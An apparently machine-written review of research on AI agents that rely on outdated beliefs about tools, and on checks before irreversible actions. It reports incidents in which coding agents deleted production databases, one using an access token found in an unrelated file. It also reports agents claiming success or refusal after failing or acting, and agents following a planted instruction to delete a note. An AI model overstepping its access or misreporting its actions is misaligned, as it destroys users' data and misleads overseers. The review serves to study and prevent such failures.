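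Across 15 models, the share of episodes in which the agent completed all five tasks fell from 32 to 23 percent when tool names were swapped between functions. The study's headline drop, from 93 to 3 percent, also includes the effects of meaningless names, random failures and time limits, so most of it isn't due to outdated beliefs. In one run, Qwen 3.6 27B kept using `fn_fc40` to search for files after that name had been reassigned to another function. When it got empty results, it repeatedly tried new search patterns instead of questioning the tool.

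Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with and without the changes, but it made an average of 2.33 calls per task to names that had changed. Some of these calls are unavoidable, since an agent has to call a changed name once to notice the change. This count is less informative than how agents searched for the function they needed.

An agent with a complete list of the old names could have found it cheaply. Suppose it calls the old name for "read file" and gets "list folder" instead. The function "list folder" must have moved, so the agent looks up its old name and calls that next. The seven names form a single cycle, so repeating this step leads to "read file" after at most six extra calls. A task needs four functions, so the expected number of extra calls is

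6 × (1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4)) ≈ 4.25

Here C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four functions from n, and the expression in parentheses is the chance that at least one of the four has moved. Gemini 3.1 Pro actually needed about 24 extra actions per task and Claude Sonnet 5 about 32. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because neither had identified all 28 functions before the first change. But even when they had the information needed for the next step, they took that step no more often, or only slightly more often, than chance would predict.

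More reasoning helped the agents finish but did not make them search much more cleverly. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10 percent of the episodes with changed names at low reasoning effort and 90 percent at high effort. A persistent memory also raised completion in all four models tested with it, but it increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's calls to outdated names from 2.38 to 2.76 per task, which suggests that old entries stayed in the memory.

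*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. Agents scheduled meetings using three groups of equivalent tools, and only one group worked at a time. Which group worked changed during the session, while all the tool definitions stayed the same. The tools that had stopped working returned a failure message, unlike the calendar that ignored `attendees`.

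When the working group of tools changed to one that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did not call it in 57 percent of the turns that followed. The figure was 39 percent for MiMo-V2.5, 34 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 usually finished the task because it called several groups at once, which is safe for looking up a free time slot but not for sending an email.

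Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The study's main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but barely changed the scores of the other two models. The instruction relies on a failure message, so it would not have helped the agent that left Grace and Erin off the invitation.

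The stronger models in these tests were generally better at giving up a tool that visibly failed. None of the studies included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better still. For silent changes, however, the six models that Xu and colleagues tested differed mainly in whether they looked at what they had stored. A more capable model that does not look would have no failure to react to.

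## Whether agents notice that a tool's result is wrong

An agent can correct an outdated belief about a tool on its own only if a result conflicts with that belief and the agent treats the conflict as a problem. Most researchers who study this replace a correct value with a wrong one and record how agents respond. These tests measure how critically agents read results. Whether the same skill would reveal an unannounced change to a tool depends on what the tool's replies contain.

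### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early test, gave five models 300 arithmetic problems together with the output of a calculator that was sometimes wrong. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it.

GPT-3.5 was better at judging whether a calculator's output was correct than at finding the right answer itself. When it had to solve the problem without writing out its reasoning, it gave the right answer 23 percent of the time with the broken calculator. When it only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, it was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

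People catch a tool's errors because they have a rough idea of the answer. Sun and colleagues give the example of 120 × 131, which must end in zero. A model likewise needs an expectation that doesn't come from the tool, and for arithmetic it has one. An agent with an outdated belief about a tool also has an expectation, but that expectation is wrong.

### Results with and without an error message

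*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested agents in the middle of longer tasks. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and included managing files, trading stocks and booking travel. In each trial, a program between the agent and its tools caused at most one fault. The call could time out, the tool could disappear, the tool could reject an argument as if the argument had been renamed, or the call could succeed but return a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

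Six models ran 1,920 trials. Kraishan left out 226 in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Without being told which trials contained a fault, another model then judged from the call, the result and what the agent wrote next whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. On 92 trials that Kraishan also judged by hand, the model's judgments matched Kraishan's 86 percent of the time.

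| What happened | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Argument rejected | 284 | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| No fault, and the call succeeded | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents treated 91.3 percent of the explicit errors as problems. The rate was nearly the same for all three kinds of explicit error, although each requires a different response. The rate was 32 percentage points lower for wrong values, which came without an error message.

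Agents reported a problem in 58.8 percent of the trials with a wrong value, but they also did so in 26.8 percent of the trials in which the call had worked (last row). The test environments produce genuine errors of their own, such as failed logins and low balances, so an agent may have a problem to report even when nobody has tampered with a result. If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8 percent of the wrong-value trials anyway, the wrong value changed their response in about 44 percent of the remaining trials, since (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44. This estimate is rough because the rate for wrong values varied greatly between tasks.

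Newer models did not do better in a study of online shopping workflows. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is about tools that change after developers have built an agent around them. In its example, a tool describes a user's main interest as "local sports". After an update, it returns "blockchain" because one of the football videos the user watched mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens.

In one study, ten models received partly completed workflows in which one earlier result was wrong. The models noticed the error in 21 to 34 percent of runs, with Claude Opus 4.8 at the top of that range. These rates are not directly comparable with Kraishan's, because an agent counted as noticing the error only if it both pointed out the problem and did something about it. Task success fell from 72–83 percent with correct values to 28–40 percent with wrong ones.

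Models noticed 34 percent of wrong numbers but only 10 percent of categories that were too broad or too narrow. An agent can notice that such a category is wrong only by comparing it with the other information it has about the user.

### Doubts that never reach the user

Kraishan tested three pairs of models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Only one model in each pair reasons at length before answering. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often than their partners, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups were about equally likely to end the task as expected.

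The comparison covers only three pairs, so it is weak evidence that reasoning makes agents less likely to notice errors. Most of the difference came from Qwen, and the DeepSeek reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The measure also counts an agent as having missed an error if it noticed the error but did not mention it.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that agents often do not mention their doubts about a tool's result. They tested 14 models with a web search, a second model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They changed only the part of each result that mattered for the answer. For example, they changed search results about Germany's current chancellor to name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

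A model that repeats a wrong search result may have had no way to detect the error, so Yang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave up an answer it had gotten right without the tool.

| Tool | Wrong value in the final answer | Same, for questions the model had answered correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

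All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II instead after reading altered search results. In a smaller search test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and two other leading models repeated about half the wrong values.

In the runs where two Qwen models reported a wrong result from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 percent of the time for one model and 96 percent for the other, and often included the correct number. Across all models, only 4.2 percent of the answers that repeated a wrong search or code result warned the user. The models therefore noticed more than their answers showed, which may partly explain Kraishan's finding about reasoning models. In this study, reasoning made the Qwen models less likely to repeat wrong values from any of the three tools.

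Six models repeated 40.2 percent of the wrong calculations when these came from the code tool, but 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same numbers. The two tests also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call a tool, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap. The gap still suggests the models could have caught many of the errors they passed on.

### When a tool is worse than no tool

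In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow wrong tool results only when they have nothing better to go on. If so, an agent given misleading information should do no worse than one given none. They gave agents the same instructions and tools in three conditions, in which the tool returned the right information, misleading information, or no information about the task.

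HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several pages. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by how well their words matched the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with the right pages, 52.7 with no information, and 2.8 when every search returned the wrong pages. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7 in the same conditions. Qwen also answered 83 percent of math problems correctly with correct calculator results, 52 percent without results, and 14 percent with wrong ones.

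Wrong pages did less harm when later searches returned correct ones. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen scored 39.1, well above its score with no information. An agent can therefore recover from an early wrong result if it later gets good evidence. But after a silent change, the tool keeps behaving in the new way, so calling it again may not provide that evidence.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues also tried accepting a search result only if repeated searches gave similar ones. This helped Qwen a little but made Llama-3.1-8B worse. Even when the check rejected nearly all the wrong pages, Qwen gained little, because it then had to rely on its own knowledge. A tool whose behavior has changed would pass this check, since it gives the same answer every time.

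These models are old, and newer ones may be better at resisting misleading tool outputs. An agent that schedules meetings also can't do without its calendar tool. But the results show that an agent can do much worse with a faulty tool than with no tool.

### Telling agents to check

Kraishan added one sentence to the instructions of the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The share of wrong values the models treated as problems barely changed, from 60.6 percent without the sentence to 59.6 percent with it.

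In *Tools Fail*, by contrast, warning GPT-3.5 that the tool can give incorrect answers raised its accuracy from 46 to 81 percent when the model wrote out its reasoning. Kraishan suggests that judging one result on request is easier than noticing an error while carrying out a plan.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a warning also helped in longer tasks. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, told agents that tools might fail and described ways to recover. When a tool returned a wrong result once, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success from 7 to 43 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6 to 28 percent. Both succeeded more than 70 percent of the time when nothing went wrong. Some of the wrong results were impossible, such as a negative number of items in stock, so they may have been easier to spot than Kraishan's. The warning was also more specific than Kraishan's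 sentence, which did not mention that a tool could be wrong or what to do about it.

Telling an agent what to do about a wrong result may matter more than warning it that the result is wrong. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, used a program to check each result against rules learned from earlier, fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive. When a result broke a rule, the program attached a note naming the problem and listing tools that might help. On tasks from Zhu and colleagues' collection, this raised the completion rate from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. In a separate test, the note did not help without the list of tools.

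The program detected only 46 percent of faults from a list that other researchers had compiled from real incidents. Silent changes could be even harder to detect. One type of rule only requires a field in the reply to repeat the value the agent sent. If the tool's scale had been reversed, the reply would still pass that rule, and the value would also pass a simple read-back.

A reminder can also make agents check more without making them much more successful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues asked three models to consider, before using each result, whether it needed verification. All three noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, but their success improved at most modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not improve at all. Some agents obtained the right value but then, for instance, merged it with another or replaced it with their own guess. The Carnegie Mellon monitor and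 the AGNI tests, described earlier, also showed agents noticing a problem without solving it.

### Whether the agent could have known

An agent that relies on a false result may have ignored evidence against it or never seen any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *SSCBench*. They ran agents on simulated airline and shop tasks, introduced one false statement into each run, and recorded when the agent first saw enough evidence to refute it. They included only cases in which the agent could have obtained such evidence with its normal tools before using the false information.

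In some runs, the tool's reply contained evidence of the error. The researchers changed the date of a return flight so that it came before the outbound flight, which was listed in the same reply. The agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

The case closest to a silent change involved a reservation. The agent asked the airline's system to change a flight, and the system returned "success" but left the reservation as it was. Reading the reservation again would have revealed this. He, Dong and colleagues ran this test with five models:

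| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false "success" |
|---|---|---|
| Before it used the reported change | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterward | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Most agents that read the reservation before relying on the change were not fooled, and all the others were. GPT-5.6-luna read it first in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none of its 30. A simple count of fooled agents would hide this difference and make DeepSeek-V4-Pro seem to ignore evidence it had not seen.

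The table alone does not prove that rereading the reservation protected agents, because different models reread it at different times, but a second test makes this more likely. The original setup contained a cue that led agents to reread the reservation. When the researchers removed the cue, the number of runs in which agents reread it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and none of those 18 did so in time. The number of runs in which agents relied on the false "success" rose from 76 to all 115.

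Late evidence still helped in one respect. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation only afterward, 26 stopped claiming that the change had gone through. But of the 17 that had seen it in time and were fooled anyway, 14 still claimed at the end that it had.

### A normal reply to a wrong action

In Kraishan's trials, the returned value was wrong but the stored data were right. As a result, agents that received a wrong value left the environment in the expected state about as often as agents in fault-free runs (60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent). The harm was mainly in what the agents told the user. By contrast, when a tool that writes data changes silently, its reply looks right but the stored data are wrong.

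| Case | Reply | Stored data | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan's wrong values | Wrong | Right | The reply itself, or a second call |
| The unchanged reservation | Normal | Wrong | Reading the reservation |
| A meeting without its guests | Normal | Wrong | Reading the meeting |
| A reversed scale, with priorities shown in words | Normal | Wrong | Reading the task |
| A reversed scale, with priorities shown as numbers | Normal | Wrong | Nothing the tool returns about that task |

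Kraishan's figure of 58.8 percent therefore applies to changes that put a visibly odd value in a reply, such as a search tool that starts leaving out results, and not to silent changes in general. The reservation example is a better model for a tool that writes data, but it is still an easy case, because an agent that looks can recognize the old flight. The experienced agents in the previous section, which reported success after almost every failure, had usually received a normal acknowledgement and not looked further.

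In the last row of the table, checking does not help the agent either. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of agents that repeat requests by mistake, calls two situations observation-equivalent if the agent gets the same reply in both and any reads it makes in the meantime return the same data. Suppose a request times out and the agent finds nothing stored. The service may have lost the request, or it may still be carrying it out. If it is still carrying it out, sending the request again creates a duplicate.

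Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why better reasoning about the reply cannot help. For a reply r,

odds of a change after r = odds before r × P(r | changed) / P(r | unchanged)

Suppose an agent starts with a 1 percent suspicion that the priority scale has been reversed. Both versions reply "accepted" to every valid call, so that reply should leave its suspicion at 1 percent. So should reading the task back and seeing the 1 it sent. But if the service shows priorities in words, the changed version will return "Low". If the unchanged version would do so only once in 10,000 calls, through some glitch, then "Low" is 10,000 times as likely to come from the changed version's handling of a call as from the unchanged version's, and the agent should now be about 99 percent sure that the scale has changed.

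Outdated information raises the same difficulty. Zhang, Lin and colleagues listed outdated values as one kind of error a tool can return, but left them out of their benchmark. An agent would need earlier evidence or evidence with a date to recognize such a value, and their workflows contained neither.

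## When to check a tool before an action that cannot be undone

When a tool has changed without notice, reading back the result of each call limits the harm only if the agent can fix its first wrong call. If that call sent a payment, for example, the agent would find the error only after the money had gone.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A deleted file with no copy fails the first condition. A payment fails the second, because the recipient has to return the money, and a message fails the third once an outsider has read it. The agent may also misreport what it did. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether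 agents hold back when they should, describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

Agents increasingly use tools that change things. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) cites a count in which such tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

Testing one of these tools can do the same harm as the real call. A test payment moves money, and a test invitation reaches the guests. ProbeID sends hundreds of probes to a unit converter, and if the tool made bank transfers instead, those probes would be hundreds of transfers. Cleaning up after a test is not always possible. When Waghmare and Sufi created a database table and then deleted it, one type of table left an empty internal table behind. When they undid a Git commit made in the middle of a merge, the files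 came back but Git had lost its record of the merge.

### Weighing a check against its cost

Checking every call would be slow and expensive, so the agent or its operator has to decide which calls justify it. Ordinary expected-value reasoning gives a simple rule, which is to check when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·F

Here p is the chance that the agent's belief about the tool is outdated, d is the chance that the check reveals an outdated belief, and L is the loss the agent avoids when it does. Their product is the average loss that a check avoids. On the right, c is the loss from running the check, f is the chance that it raises an alarm when the belief is correct, and F is the loss from a false alarm.

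L includes only the loss that the agent cannot repair afterwards. If a tool's priority scale has been reversed, that loss may be a few seconds with a task in the wrong place, so reading the task back afterwards is enough. For a payment, the loss can be the whole amount.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agent pays invoices through a tool that used to take amounts in cents. After an unannounced change, the tool takes dollars. The agent still sends 4000 for a $40 invoice, and the supplier receives $4,000. Some suppliers return the excess and others don't, so the company estimates its average loss at $1,000. Before each payment, the agent could request a preview that shows the amount with its currency. The preview costs 10 cents in model calls and reveals 80 percent of the changes that would cause a loss. It raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time, and each false alarm costs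 $10 in employee time.

False alarms therefore add about 10 cents to the average cost of a check, for a total of 20 cents. If the agent's belief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being outdated, the check saves 0.001 × 0.8 × $1,000, or 80 cents, which is four times its cost. At 1 in 10,000, it saves only 8 cents and isn't worth running. The savings equal the cost when that chance is about 1 in 4,000.

False alarms can make up most of the cost. *Look Before You Leap* describes a program that checks shell commands before they run. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8 percent of the invalid ones but also flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones. At that false-alarm rate, the company's break-even point would move from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 730. However, all the false alarms came from the part of the program that checks a command's options. The other parts, which check the syntax and whether the named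 program exists, caught half of the errors. An operator could run checks like these on every call and use the rest only on calls with a high L.

None of those checks would detect the switch from cents to dollars, because 4000 is a valid amount in both versions. A figure such as 95.8 percent therefore measures d only for invalid commands, and the same program's d for a silent change may be close to zero.

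### When the estimates are poor

The company has no good way to estimate p. ProbeID's census was too small to rule out that 5 percent of tools change their meaning within eleven weeks, which would make p about 1 in 200 for a week-old belief. The break-even point of 1 in 4,000 lies between zero and that value, so the data can't settle whether the company should check. The company's own record of successful payments can't settle it either, because the tool may have changed since the last one.

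L is hard to estimate because rare disasters can account for most of the average. If one wrong payment in 1,000 costs the company $1 million, that possibility raises L from $1,000 to $2,000. A company that has seen only a dozen wrong payments has probably never seen one that expensive, so the average of its past losses is probably too low.

An agent's estimate of L often depends on the belief that needs checking. If the agent thinks a command deletes only temporary copies, it will set L near zero and skip the check. An operator can avoid this by basing L on the most a call could destroy with its permissions, whatever the agent expects it to do. Two incidents in 2026 show how much these two estimates can differ.

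### Two deletions that looked safe

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes losing the database of an online course platform on February 26. Grigorev managed the platform's servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists what it manages in a "state file". That file was still on an old computer when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Terraform on a new one. Without the file, Terraform treated the platform as nonexistent and started to build a second copy of its infrastructure. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

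Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this seemed logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the real database and its automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of student work. Staff at Amazon's cloud service found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

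The agent's belief was outdated in a broad sense. The command `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates while the state file listed nothing else, but once the old file was in place, it covered the whole platform. Terraform itself had not changed, but the agent had changed the file that determined the command's effect.

In the second incident, the belief had apparently never been true. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, describes what happened in April to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a password or key. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used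 it to delete the volume with a single call. The volume held the live database and its backups.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model can make up such an explanation afterwards, so its answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But neither Crane nor Railway describes any earlier time when the guess would have been right.

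*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms the call and adds that the company later recovered the data. Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway gave the API the same 48 hours. This makes `volumeDelete` safer, but it also changes what the call does without changing its name. A program that uses it to erase personal data immediately would now be relying on an outdated belief.

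A well-known earlier case also involved a belief that was never true. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder in July 2025 but carried on as if it had succeeded. It then moved a user's files to the missing folder, and the moves overwrote all but one of them. The user's original post is no longer online, so the surviving accounts are second-hand. Listing the folder's contents before the first move would have revealed the mistake.

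### What each check can miss

This table lists the checks roughly in order of increasing effort. Later checks usually protect against more, but each has gaps.

| Check | Main cost | Silent changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | One extra call | Changes only in the code that performs the real operation |
| Draft | An extra call and a review | Changes to what happens on sending |
| Test account | Setup and upkeep | Changes that affect only the live system |
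| Small, reversible first call | A minor real effect | Changes that depend on the size or target of the call |
| Snapshot | Storage and practice restores | All of them, since it only limits the loss |
| Human confirmation | Time and attention | Changes that the prompt does not show |

In a dry run, the tool reports what it would do without doing it. Grigorev's first warning came when Terraform's `plan` command listed many new resources although the platform already existed. But a preview is only useful if it matches the real operation. Developers may, for example, change the code that makes a payment and forget to update the code that previews it.

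The request for a dry run can itself become outdated. Suppose a service renames its `dry_run` field to `preview` and, like the calendar service, ignores fields it doesn't recognize. An agent that still sends `dry_run` would run the real operation, so it is safer to try the dry run first on something that doesn't matter.

When an agent creates a draft, the service stores the message or payment and waits for a separate call to send it. The agent can read the draft to check which recipients or amount the service recorded. Railway's "staged changes" work this way for servers, and nothing takes effect until the user deploys them. But a draft cannot show what the tool adds when it sends, as in `postmark-mcp`, where the code that sent the email also added a hidden recipient.

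In a test account with fake money or recipients, an agent can try the complete operation, including the final step. But the test system may run a different version from the live one, so a correct result doesn't prove that the live tool works the same way. The test account also has to be fully separated from the live system. Crane's agent was working in staging, but the token it found gave it access to everything.

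An agent can also test the live tool with a call that would do little harm if it went wrong. In the hypothetical company, paying a $2 invoice first would have sent $200, revealing the new unit at a much lower cost than sending $4,000. This test misses changes that affect only large payments or particular recipients. An agent that assumes it can reverse the first payment is also relying on a belief about the refund tool, which may have changed too.

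Some calls can include their own check with almost no extra work. In *Look Before You Leap*, edits that specified a line number corrupted 99.1 percent of files after the text had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed with an error instead. A request to delete a database could likewise include its expected name, so that the service refuses if the name doesn't match. Such checks protect against outdated beliefs about the data, but not against a service that starts ignoring them.

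**Snapshots.** A snapshot reduces L but gives no information about the tool. In both incidents, the deletion also removed the backups that the owners were counting on. Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi changed a file as an agent might, then later edited a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the later edit in all four trials. A merge that compared the saved, changed and latest versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

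Agents can also be wrong about whether recovery is possible. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, an agent told a user that it couldn't restore a database, but the restore worked. Grigorev now restores a backup every night and runs a query on the restored copy, which tests the recovery process as well as the backup.

*POLAR*, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), describes a gate that blocks a call unless it finds other calls that would undo the first. Average scores rose for four of the six agents tested on airline tasks. But the gate relies on a description of what each tool does, so if a tool used to undo a call changes unannounced, the gate could treat an irreversible call as safe.

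**Human confirmation.** A person asked to confirm a call can catch a mistake only if something in the prompt looks wrong. Someone who remembers that the payment tool takes cents will approve "pay 4000" for a $40 invoice, even if the tool now takes dollars. Grigorev was watching the agent and shared its mistaken belief. The prompt should show the effect the tool reports, such as "$4,000.00 to this supplier", and not just the arguments the agent wrote. Prompts should also be rare, because frequent ones cause approval fatigue.

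Many agents never ask for approval before a destructive action. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *When Neither Side Confirms*, from a sample of 1,000 code repositories, that 90 percent of destructive tools on MCP servers have no confirmation step of their own. By default, 32 of 41 popular open-source clients and development kits don't ask for approval either. Some tools require an argument such as `confirm=true`, but the model can supply it without asking anyone. In one test, a planted instruction told agents to delete an extra note but didn't mention the argument. The agents supplied it anyway and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

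### Labels for read-only and destructive tools

A client could decide which calls to check from the labels that MCP lets publishers attach to their tools. `readOnlyHint` means a tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` means its changes may delete or overwrite something instead of only adding to it. Two other labels cover whether a client can safely repeat a call and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a client should assume that a tool without labels can make changes, destroy things, cause further effects when a call is repeated, and interact with the outside world.

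The labels are a rough guide to L, but they come from the publisher. When MCP's developers discussed the idea, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label it can't trust. They compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much to rely on it. A dishonest publisher can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only. A label can also become outdated, for example if a tool that only displayed reports starts emailing them to a team.

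Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, part of the official development kit, advises clients never to base decisions about using a tool on labels from untrusted servers. A less strict rule would be to heed a "destructive" label from anyone but accept "read-only" only from trusted publishers. That would seem reasonable because a false "destructive" label leads to an unnecessary question for the user, while a false "read-only" label removes a question that might have prevented a loss.

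Many tools have no labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no labels on 58.8 percent of 2,766 tools. Every server in the sample had labels on either all of its tools or none.

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if clients followed the cautious default and asked for approval unless a tool was labeled safe. They paired 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools. The share of pairs in which a call could run without any enforced approval would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. In the remaining pairs, the destructive tool is labeled safe. But for tools that had looked destructive and turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user has to approve the call would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent.

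The labels also can't mark an action as reversible at a price, such as a booking with a cancellation fee. Waghmare and Sufi rate tools on a five-level scale that includes this case. For 118 of 481 tools, MCP's labels led to a different level from the one in their registry. But the registry's ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched it. The disagreement therefore doesn't show whether the labels or the registry are right.

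### Which beliefs agents choose to check

An agent that can't check everything may choose the wrong things to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories inherited from earlier work and let them look up the source records of only two. According to one memory, a targeted discount had driven customers away and the company must not use it again. In some episodes, a newer record had withdrawn this prohibition, and the agent would have found the change by looking up the source. The agent then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, which made the discount tempting.

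Six Claude and GPT models looked up the prohibition in only 20.1 percent of episodes, although a random choice would have found it a third of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the same memory, the models looked that memory up in 66.9 percent of episodes. Models seem to check a memory less often when it reads like a settled rule.

After the newer record withdrew the prohibition, 77.3 percent of the agents' decisions still followed it. All 32 agents that looked up the record followed the new version, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't. The problem mostly disappeared with a larger budget, as agents looked up the prohibition in 88.7 percent of episodes when they had four lookups, up from 5.3 percent when they had one.

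It also helped to add a sentence telling agents to prefer memories that state a limit on an action they are considering. In a version with three such memories and two lookups, the number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made no clear difference. The added sentence had an advantage, however, because the outdated prohibition applied to the action that the situation made tempting.

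The memories in Nakayashiki's paper concerned business decisions, not tools, and the outdated one made agents too cautious. Before a deletion, a dangerous memory is more likely to be reassuring, such as "this command removes only temporary copies". The added sentence could even steer an agent away from checking that memory, because the memory states no limit.

An agent can work out what to check from the action it is about to take. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) is a benchmark of 656 cases in which an agent must establish certain facts before it acts. Before issuing a refund, for example, the agent must identify the charge, verify that the charge is a duplicate and establish that the conditions for a refund are met. An operator could add facts about the refund tool to these checks, such as whether it still reads amounts in cents.
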